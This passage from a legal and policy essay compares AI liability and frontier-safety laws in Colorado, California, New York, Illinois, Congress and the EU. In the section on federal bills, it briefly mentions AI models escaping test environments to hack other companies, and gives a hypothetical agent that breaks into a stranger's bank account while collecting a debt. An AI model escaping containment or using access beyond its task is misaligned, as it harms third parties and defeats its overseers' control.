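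The timing suggests that the lawsuit did not remove the duty. Polis had objected to the duty two years earlier, and the proposal that became the new law came out more than three weeks before xAI sued. The pause of 27 April also removed the legislature's most urgent reason to act, because the attorney general could no longer begin enforcing the old law on 30 June. Lawmakers still replaced the law within three weeks. Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the 2024 law, had predicted that they would, and told Bloomberg that acting at the end of a session was normal in Colorado.

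The executive order is harder to rule out as a cause. It came before the March proposal, while the working group was still negotiating, and it threatened Colorado by name. Legislators who had failed to agree in 2025 may have compromised more readily in 2026 because federal money was at risk. But Polis had been pushing in the same direction as the proposal since 2024, and according to EPIC he had publicly supported the moratorium on state AI laws, so he did not need Washington to persuade him.

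Events in other states support this reading. Levy reports that governors had vetoed or otherwise derailed several broad AI bills, including some that would have held developers accountable for bias, because they thought the bills too burdensome for the industry. Governors were therefore willing to block broad duties without a federal lawsuit. After the executive order, states kept passing narrower laws, such as those on chatbots and children.

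Colorado would probably have dropped the duty of care without federal pressure, though perhaps later. The competitiveness argument that probably influenced the result was Polis's concern for his state's technology sector, rather than the federal argument about foreign rivals.

### Enforcement and the lawsuit now

The lawsuit's clearest effect is on the new law. Chung's order also covers any replacement passed in the same session and, as worded, protects every company, not only xAI. The attorney general may not investigate or penalise violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban on enforcement. xAI does not have to file that request until 28 days after the state finishes its rules for the new law.

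Weiser must adopt those rules by 1 January 2027. He scheduled a public hearing for 26 October 2026, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). As of mid-November, the docket had no new substantive filings since April, and no court had ruled on any of the constitutional claims. If the rules become final on the last permitted day, xAI has until 29 January to file, and the court will then need time to decide.

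EPIC thinks the repeal may have made some or all of the claims moot, meaning there is no longer a live dispute over them for the court to decide. The equal protection claims now look weakest, because the new law does not mention algorithmic discrimination. A free speech claim against the new disclosure duties is still possible, and xAI has already sued over California's training data disclosure law.

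If a Denver employer uses ranking software in February 2027 and never tells the applicants, it will probably break the new law without consequence. The attorney general has agreed not to pursue violations from that period, even after the lawsuit ends, and the applicants cannot sue under the new law.

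## California and New York: from care to disclosure for frontier developers

Colorado dropped its duty of reasonable care in May 2026 but kept duties to inform people. California and New York had already made a similar change for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Both legislatures passed bills that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Both governors objected, and the laws that followed mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report accidents.

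### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* in August 2024. The bill covered developers that had used more than 10^26 calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and more than $100 million of computing power to train a model, as well as companies that had spent more than $10 million extensively retraining such a model. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, so it would not have helped the patient who took ibuprofen on a chatbot's advice.

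Before training began, the developer would have had to secure the model against theft, build the ability to shut it down completely, and publish a protocol describing its safety tests and the conditions for a shutdown. Before release, it would have had to test the model and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. An independent auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

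The bill would have made a developer liable only if it broke one of the bill's duties, which included taking reasonable care. Only the attorney general could have sued. If a violation caused injury or property damage, or threatened public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 per cent for a later violation. A developer that had spent $200 million on computing power would have risked $20 million and then $60 million, plus damages. Michigan Public (2024) reported more broadly that the bill would have made companies legally liable for harms caused by their models. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), misreadings of this kind influenced the final amendments.

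### The governor's reasons

Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) begins by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which Newsom treated as a source of responsibility to regulate the industry, not as a ground for the veto. The competitiveness argument comes later, in half a sentence warning that the bill might curtail "the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good". This is the growth version of the argument, and it names no rival country. The only race the message mentions is the one "to regulate a technology still in its infancy". Michigan Public's report, by contrast, described the veto in the context of Silicon Valley's part in a global AI race.

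Newsom objected mainly to the bill's threshold. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions. But if small models are dangerous too, the remedy is to extend the duty to them. And a large model that one person uses for basic tasks may still be able to help another person with a pathogen.

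Newsom also wanted evidence. He wrote that any solution should be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do, and he pointed to the work the US AI Safety Institute was already doing. This is a better reason, because in 2024 nobody had much data on how often developers' safeguards failed. But waiting for evidence could mean waiting for a catastrophe, and Newsom agreed with the bill's author that the state could not do that.

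Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House of Representatives, wrote that "AI springs from California" and thanked Newsom for helping small entrepreneurs and academics rather than big companies, as quoted in Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Few of those entrepreneurs and academics would have spent enough to owe any duty under the bill, but it might have affected them indirectly if large developers had stopped releasing models that start-ups adapt.

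The lack of evidence and the burden on the industry could each have been enough for Newsom to veto the bill, though his message gives much more space to evidence. He was willing to regulate AI companies, having signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the 30 days before the veto. His objection to a threshold based on the computing power used in training can hardly have decided the matter, because SB 53, which he signed a year later, also uses one.

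### SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 the stricter version of the same law. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they will find and reduce catastrophic risks, and to share their assessments of those risks. Frontier developers must also publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives the deadline for reporting incidents as 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent. The law also protects employees who raise concerns.

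SB 53 contains no general duty of care and no ban on releasing a dangerous model. It keeps SB 1047's plan for a public computing cluster, which the legislative analysis *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) describes as a way to expand research. Such a cluster could help start-ups without reducing anyone's safety duty.

Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a federal framework, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's governor followed the blueprint within three months.

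### How New York rewrote the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The passed text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) required large developers to put "appropriate safeguards" in place against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and barred them from deploying a model that created such a risk. The bill was shorter than SB 1047 and had no shutdown duty.

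Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature replace most of it. Her opening proposal in the negotiations was almost identical to SB 53, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

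| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE as passed (2025) | RAISE as amended (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General duty to prevent harm | Reasonable care | None | Appropriate safeguards | None |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
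| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if harm is imminent |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of training compute cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Hochul gave two grounds. In her approval memorandum, she wrote that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). In her announcement, she praised a "unified benchmark" with California while the federal government lagged behind (quoted in eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*). This is the simplification version of the competitiveness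 argument, with no mention of a foreign rival.

The complaint about specificity fits the release ban, because "unreasonable risk" is hard to judge in advance. It doesn't explain why the fines fell by 90%, since a vague duty and a large fine are separate problems. It also doesn't explain why the duty to publish a framework now applies only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The bill as passed used spending on computing power instead. City & State New York pointed out that this test would have covered well-funded developers with little revenue, as well as companies in countries such as China, which generally earn less. The change therefore gives some foreign rivals a lighter duty than the largest American companies, so concern about competition with China doesn't explain it either.

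Copying California's law explains these features better, and industry pressure probably led New York to copy it. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, write that the governor balanced business concerns. Newsom's veto therefore probably led New York to lose its duty of safeguards too, because without the veto Hochul would have had no weaker California law to copy. Similarly, the Hangzhou judges relied on a choice that regulators had made two years earlier.

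The sponsors won some things back. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days that Hochul had proposed from California's law, and a reasonable belief that one has occurred is enough to require a report. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules and charges the large developers for its costs. New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, which contains the amended text, counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in one incident, while the passed bill's definition of critical harm started at 100. Large developers must send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. A developer may satisfy the incident rules by following an equivalent or stricter federal standard that the office has approved and sending New York copies of its reports, which simplifies compliance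 while the state still gets the same information.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law also lacks the audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. The legislature, not Hochul, removed both before passing the bill.

### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It resembles the other two, but also requires developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Audits were among the duties Newsom had vetoed. The reporting and whistleblower rules start in January 2027, and the framework and audit rules in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*,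 2026).

Illinois had less to lose than California from a stricter duty because none of the best-known frontier developers has its headquarters there. None has its headquarters in New York either, so the location of headquarters can't be the whole explanation.

Levi and colleagues describe a growing patchwork of state laws, while Davis Wright Tremaine, another law firm, describes three laws so alike that they amount to a national standard. The second description seems more accurate for frontier developers, because a company that prepares one framework for all three states and reports within New York's deadline will meet most of the laws' requirements. The patchwork complaint, which also helped to end Colorado's duty, is therefore weak here.

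### Was disclosure the better choice?

The best case for disclosure is that nobody yet knew what reasonable care meant. In 2024 no court or regulator had decided which tests a careful developer would run before releasing a model that might help someone make a pathogen, or what result should stop the release. Like businesses in Colorado, developers could not have known in advance what the law required. If developers have to publish their tests and thresholds, regulators can compare them, and a legislature can later turn the best practices into rules. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* makes roughly this argument, describing California as building the evidence for future regulation without freezing the technology. Disclosure is also easy to enforce, since anyone can check whether a framework is on a website.

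New York's law goes a little further than disclosure. A large developer chooses the safety measures in its framework, but the attorney general can fine it for failing to follow them.

People who wanted a duty of care reply that this lets a company set its own standard. A company can be fined if its framework promises outside experts two weeks of testing and they get only one, but it risks very little if the framework promises only to consult experts where appropriate. New York's legislators tried to prevent this by requiring frameworks to describe "in detail" how the company handles each risk, but a company can still describe a weak plan in detail. The fines are also small, since a million dollars is less than one day's revenue for the smallest company that the framework duty covers.

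Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, called its veto a "missed opportunity" that left people less safe. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, accepted the compromise on that bill but described SB 53 as a first step rather than an upper limit.

The case for disclosure was stronger in 2024 than it is now. In 2026 New York's legislature found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, so a court or regulator now has something to compare a careless developer with. SB 1047 also listed the main steps for taking "reasonable care", as Colorado's 2024 law did. If disclosure is meant to build up evidence, somebody also has to act on that evidence. New York's new office must recommend any changes to the law in a yearly report, starting in 2028, but no legislature has promised to reconsider a duty of care by a particular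 date.

### What a published framework does in court

An injured person can still sue for ordinary negligence, even though these statutes impose no duty of care. New York's amended law creates no private right to sue over a violation, but it preserves all rights and remedies under other laws. Following a framework is not a defence, just as an inspector's certificate did not protect the steamboat company in *Swarthout*.

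Suppose a developer's framework promises to test whether every new model can help make pathogens. The developer skips the test to meet a launch date, and an attacker uses the model to make a toxin that kills several people. The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. The families can sue for negligence and show the jury the framework. American courts commonly admit a company's breach of its own safety rules as evidence of negligence, but not as conclusive proof. The families can also show that rival developers published stricter tests.

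SB 1047 would have written this reasoning into statute. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers, with each factor "relevant but not conclusive". Under ordinary negligence law, too, a poor industry standard does not protect a company that follows it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though tugs did not yet customarily carry radios. This standard is stricter than the Hangzhou court's rule, which requires a chatbot only to be as reliable as the market average.

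Even with a framework, the families would have to persuade a judge that the developer owed them a duty to guard against a stranger's crime, and then prove that the skipped test would have prevented the deaths. SB 1047 would have helped establish that duty by declaring that developers must take reasonable care against this kind of harm, even though only the attorney general could sue under it. Evidence would also be harder to find than under SB 1047 or the RAISE Act as originally passed, which both required test records that outsiders could use to repeat a test. New York's amended law requires only published summaries. It also exempts incident reports from public records requests, so the families would have to get those reports from the company during the lawsuit.

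### Congress and the White House at the end of 2026

Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine warned that California's and New York's laws could be prime targets of President Trump's December 2025 executive order. Congress also seemed likely at first to displace state laws with a federal safety law. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a House bill that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

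Senate negotiators were then working on something closer to SB 1047. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge the decision in court. In exchange, the bill would override state AI laws. The senators had published no text, and by October they seemed far from a deal, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

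The administration meanwhile turned to voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's name for AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?*. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The White House has thus asked for the same kind of check that Illinois law will require a year later. But a company that misses the deadline breaks no law, and the public has no right to enforce the promise. As with a framework, an injured person could still use the promise as evidence.

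In October Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under that standard, a failed safety test alone would rarely be enough to block a model. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

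By December the debate had shifted. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None would preempt stronger state laws, which they call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Approach | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Independent evaluators; no binding federal safety standards | Stronger ones stay |
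| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat | Independent evaluators; government approval before release | Stronger ones stay |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies; binding safety standards; liability for harm to third parties | Stronger ones stay |

Of the three, Hashim and colleagues describe a liability rule only for the SAFE AI Act. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If a company told an AI agent to collect a debt and the agent broke into a stranger's bank account, the stranger could sue the developer. Unless the final text adds a defence of reasonable care, this would be strict liability, which SB 1047 did not contain. The rule would probably not help the patient on the blood thinner, because he was the chatbot's user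 and it took no action against him.

The draft would also let the government limit how quickly a company's models grow in capability, directly restricting the speed that advocates of competitiveness want to protect. Yet the sponsors' statement, published by the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs as *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), does not mention a foreign rival. Jacobs, a California Democrat, points to models that break out of test environments and hack other companies, and calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy, a Utah Republican, wants clear rules for companies and room for her state to set its own safeguards. The Republican representative Nathaniel Moran still raises competitiveness in an essay for Transformer, the newsletter that published the comparison, asking his party for safeguards that let America move fast.

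Most of the SAFE AI Act's duties would take effect 18 months after it became law, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. The bill has one Republican backer, and its sponsors are still seeking comments on the text. Obernolte has not joined Trahan's revised version of the FRONTIER Act. Like the driverless-vehicle bills, all three will have to be reintroduced in January if Congress does not pass them first.

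## The European Union: a withdrawn liability directive and postponed AI Act duties

In 2022 the European Commission, which drafts laws for the European Union (EU), proposed a law to help people harmed by AI win lawsuits, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. In 2026 the EU also postponed many of the duties in its AI Act, the general AI law it had passed in 2024. Over the same years, however, the EU extended strict liability to software and banned AI tools that undress people in photographs.

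### What the AI Liability Directive would have changed

An EU regulation applies directly in all 27 member states, while a directive sets rules that each state has to write into its own law. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would have left the definition of carelessness to national law but made carelessness and its effects easier to prove.

Suppose the woman with the gap in her employment applies for a warehouse job in Rotterdam instead of Denver. Ranking software puts her near the bottom of the list, and she gets a rejection email. If she sues the software's developer for carelessness, she has to prove that it was careless, that its carelessness lowered her ranking, and that she did not get the job because of the ranking. She cannot inspect the software, and the developer and employer hold all the records.

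The directive would have let a judge order either company to disclose evidence about the system if the claimant had already asked for it and had enough facts to make her claim plausible. According to a European Parliament summary, the order could cover only necessary and proportionate evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets. If the developer ignored the order, the judge would presume that it had broken its duty of care unless the developer proved otherwise.

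Suppose the records show that the developer never checked its training data for bias. She would still have to prove that this failure lowered her ranking, which might require experts to rebuild the ranking process. The directive offered a rebuttable presumption of causation. If she showed that the ranking led to her rejection, and it was reasonably likely that the missing check had lowered her ranking, the judge would presume that it had. The developer could rebut the presumption, for example by rerunning the ranking on corrected data and showing that she still came near the bottom.

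EU Law Analysis (2023), a legal blog, notes that the disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems, whereas the presumption covered all AI systems. The AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk but usually not a general chatbot, so the patient on the blood thinner could not have used the directive to get the company's test records. He could have relied on the presumption only if the judge thought it excessively difficult for him to prove causation.

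The Commission's proposal was modest compared with what the Parliament had wanted. In 2020 its members called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, according to the Parliament's tracking page, *AI liability directive*. The Commission kept fault as the basis of liability.

### Why the Commission withdrew it

The Commission announced the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive in its 2025 work programme, which it adopted on 11 February. It cited "no foreseeable agreement" and said it would consider whether to propose something else, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner who presented the list of withdrawn proposals, said that such files had been stuck "at times for many years", according to LexisNexis' *EU to withdraw AI Liability Directive unless Parliament and Council commit* (2025).

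That explanation leaves out why the liability proposal had moved so slowly. Legislators had suspended work on it until they finished the AI Act, and the Commission sent them an updated text only in July 2024. By the time of the announcement, the Parliament's legal affairs committee had held a hearing, and Axel Voss, the German conservative steering the proposal, had a timetable that ended with a vote of the full Parliament in February 2026.

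Even so, agreement was a long way off. The directive needed the approval of both the Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the national governments vote, and LexisNexis described the Council as sceptical. Poland, which chaired the Council in early 2025, was interested in continuing, but this did not mean enough other governments were. The Parliament was also divided. In May 2025 its internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and asked Voss's committee to reject it. This opinion came three months too late to have caused the withdrawal, but it makes the Commission's forecast look reasonable.

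According to LexisNexis, the Commission added the directive to its withdrawal list at the last minute, after pressure from Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner. Virkkunen argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across the member states (IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025)). Each state would have written its own law to implement it. But without the directive there are 27 national fault laws and no common rules of proof, so her objection is a better argument for replacing the directive with a regulation than for dropping it.

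In September 2024 the European Parliament's research service recommended a regulation on liability for all software, with a mixture of fault-based and strict liability. In a 2025 study for the Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, the law professor Andrea Bertolini argued for strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator answerable to the victim, as the way to avoid fragmentation. Under that rule the applicant in Rotterdam would not have to prove that anyone was careless, but she would still have to show that the system caused her loss.

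Voss blamed lobbying by large technology companies for the withdrawal. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, welcomed the withdrawal. In its press release on the work programme, the Commission wrote of the need for more "opportunities, innovation, and growth". At an AI summit in Paris, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised to cut red tape, and the US vice-president, JD Vance, criticised the EU's digital rules. Vance spoke on the day the Commission adopted its programme, so his speech can hardly have caused the decision, though the Commission already knew what American companies and officials thought of its rules.

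The European Commission's formal notice, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), appeared in October 2025. It lists the liability directive under the heading "Protecting our democracy, upholding our values" and a withdrawn patent proposal under the heading on competitiveness. The headings seem to sort proposals by subject rather than by the reason for withdrawal, so they are weak evidence of why the Commission dropped the directive.

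The competitiveness argument is therefore missing from the official reason for the withdrawal but prominent in the statements around it. It probably still decided the timing. The directive was added to the withdrawal list at the last minute, under pressure from one commissioner, and would probably have survived if the Commission had not been trying that year to show that it could simplify EU rules. It might then have failed in the Council or passed in a weaker form.

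### Strict liability for software

In September 2022, the European Commission published its *Proposal for a Directive on liability for defective products* (2022) on the same day it proposed the AI Liability Directive. This second proposal became law in October 2024 as the new Product Liability Directive. It replaces a 1985 law that already made manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products without proof of fault.

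The new directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use online. It excludes only free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. The Hangzhou judges relied partly on the needs of the industry when they decided whether a chatbot was a product or a service, a choice European judges will not have.

The directive also contains versions of both devices from the proposal that the Commission later withdrew. A judge can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and will presume a defect if it refuses. The judge will also presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The patient on the blood thinner is better off than under the withdrawn proposal, because he can obtain the company's test records and does not have to prove carelessness.

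He may still lose if a court treats the chatbot's answer as mere information. In a 2021 case, *Krone*, a reader followed an Austrian newspaper's health tip to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours and suffered a severe skin reaction. The author had meant minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive keeps the idea that information as such is not a product, so a chatbot company could argue that its answer about ibuprofen is information, like the horseradish tip. The patient would reply that the software produced the answer by malfunctioning, whereas a newspaper only carries words that a person wrote. His argument seems stronger, but no court has settled the question.

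Manufacturers also keep a defence for defects that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover, although a state may remove this defence for some products. In *Losee*, Commissioner Earl likewise left the neighbour to bear the loss from a casting flaw that no known test could reveal. The European test depends on the most advanced knowledge available, so it is harder for a company to meet than the Hangzhou court's standard, the market average. Manufacturers remain responsible for defects that their own later updates introduce.

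The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until then to write it into national law. If a state misses that deadline, the patient generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. Judges there must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the patient may have a claim against the state for the delay. Chatbots launched earlier remain under the 1985 rules, and lawyers have long disputed whether those rules cover software.

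The Product Liability Directive does not help the job applicant in Rotterdam, because it covers death, physical and psychological injury, damage to property and loss of private data, but not a lost job offer. The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive therefore hurt people like her most. Peter Craddock, a lawyer quoted by IAPP, expects that relying on national law will not usually lead to "massive differences in terms of outcome". EU equality law already makes the employer disprove discrimination once an applicant presents facts that suggest it. But those facts are hard for her to get, a problem that the disclosure rules in the withdrawn directive would have solved.

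### Draghi's report and the AI Act amendments

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and puts most of its safety duties on providers of high-risk ones. Some of these systems stand alone and serve sensitive purposes, such as ranking job applicants, scoring loan applicants or identifying people by their faces. Others are safety parts of products that already have their own rules, such as lifts and medical devices. Providers must look for risks, check their data for bias, keep records, let a human oversee the system, and assess whether it complies before they sell it. The Act set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2027 for those in products.

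The push to loosen EU rules gained strength in September 2024, when Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, published *The Future of European Competitiveness*, a report the European Commission had requested. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing by the Parliament's research service, Draghi made the rivalry version of the competitiveness argument, warning that heavy regulation "can hinder the competitiveness of EU companies compared to other blocs". National leaders then called for a "simplification revolution", and the Commission began to issue packages of amendments, known as omnibuses, on subjects from farming to chemicals. In September 2025 Draghi called for a pause in the AI Act's high-risk duties, and the Commission proposed one on 19 November 2025.

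The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) contains the final amendments, which differ a good deal from the Commission's proposal.

| Subject | AI Act of 2024 | Commission's proposal, 2025 | Adopted text, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | Once standards are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Start of duties for high-risk AI in products | 2 August 2027 | Once standards are ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
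| Systems with a listed use that the provider judges not to be high-risk | Provider registers them in a public database | No registration | Registration with fewer details |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure it | Governments encourage it | Companies must support it, but need not guarantee a level |
| Sensitive personal data for finding bias | Providers of high-risk systems, if strictly necessary | More companies, if necessary | More companies, if strictly necessary |
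| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| Simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines | Small and medium-sized companies | Also somewhat larger companies | Also somewhat larger companies |
| High-risk AI in machinery | Under the AI Act | No change | Under machinery law, with equivalent requirements to follow by August 2028 |
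| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent | No specific ban | No ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |

Support in Parliament was broad but fell over time. Two parliamentary committees backed their version in March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, and the full Parliament then approved its negotiating position with 569 votes. Negotiators from the Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May. The committees approved it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions (Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026)). The full Parliament followed on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council approved it on 29 June, and the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

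iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus*, a post on a software company's blog, takes the drop from 569 votes to 423 as a sign that simplification is divisive. The record of the vote by political group suggests a different reading. According to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, three groups on the right accounted for 135 of the 174 abstentions. Only the Left group voted mostly against, while 35 of the 46 Greens who took part voted in favour. Most of the lost support therefore came from parties that do not usually defend digital regulation. They may have thought that the deal did too little, or objected to something else in it.

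### Missing standards and the race with other blocs

The legislators justified the delay mainly by the lack of harmonised standards. A harmonised standard is a technical document that turns a broad duty, such as making a system accurate enough for its purpose, into specific tests. A company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal duty. The standards, the Commission's guidance and the national authorities that were to enforce the Act were all late. According to the reasons given at the start of the regulation, starting on time would have put the effective application of the duties at risk and greatly raised costs.

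The lack of standards and authorities is a strong reason to delay the duties for some systems. Face recognition software and many products may need a check by an independent body before sale, and a company cannot pass a check that no body has the authority to carry out. The reason is weaker for hiring software, because the AI Act lets developers assess their own compliance. Without a standard, they would have had to work out how much testing for bias is enough, which is what Colorado's businesses complained about, but they could still have kept records and told employers about the software's limits. Some of the governments that approved the delay had also helped cause it by being slow to appoint their authorities.

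Only one of the regulation's 47 numbered reasons mentions competitiveness, and it concerns standards for companies that fall under both the AI Act and product law. Politicians gave competitiveness far more prominence. In the Council of the EU's press release *Artificial Intelligence*, Marilena Raouna, a minister from Cyprus, which chaired the Council, called the law a step "towards a more competitive European Union". The press release also names Draghi's report as part of the background. Arba Kokalari, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act".

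The delay gives European companies little advantage over their foreign rivals. The AI Act covers any provider that sells in the EU, wherever it is based, so American and Chinese companies get the same sixteen months. A European start-up may still benefit more, because it sells mostly at home and spreads the cost of compliance over fewer customers than Google does. But the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, warned that simplification alone "will not reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technologies" and called for public bodies to favour European suppliers.

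CCIA Europe, whose members include large American companies, had proposed the dates that the legislators adopted. This is weak evidence of its influence, because those were the latest dates in the Commission's own proposal. Setting fixed dates also addressed the data protection authorities' complaint that a movable deadline would leave everyone unsure of the law.

The savings are also small. The Commission estimated that its proposal could save companies up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. The later start of the high-risk duties accounted for between €68 million and €204 million of this, or less than 50 cents per EU resident even at the higher figure. More than half of the total came from ending the duty to ensure that staff understand AI. The Commission did not do a separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments "technical in nature", so nobody officially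 compared these savings with the harm that the postponed duties might have prevented.

### What the critics won back

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, gave their opinion in January 2026 (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They supported simpler administration but objected to several of the changes. They warned that letting providers skip registration after deciding that their own systems were not high-risk would give them an incentive to claim the exemption wrongly and avoid public scrutiny. They wanted to keep companies' duty to train staff. They also asked legislators to keep the original dates for some duties, such as those on transparency, and to keep any delay short.

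Consumer and human rights groups went further. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, objected to the delay itself, and Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, called the package an "unprecedented attack on digital rights". Other critics contested the Commission's claim that the changes were technical. But the European Economic and Social Committee, which includes employers, unions and civil society groups, supported tying the start of the high-risk duties to the standards. It asked only that providers tell the authorities, where necessary, when they classify a system as not high-risk.

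The critics regained much of what the Commission had wanted to remove, but they did not prevent the delay to the high-risk duties. The registration duty survived, with fewer details required, and companies still have to support their staff's knowledge of AI. The strict test for using sensitive data was restored, and the grace period for marking AI-generated content was cut from six months to four.

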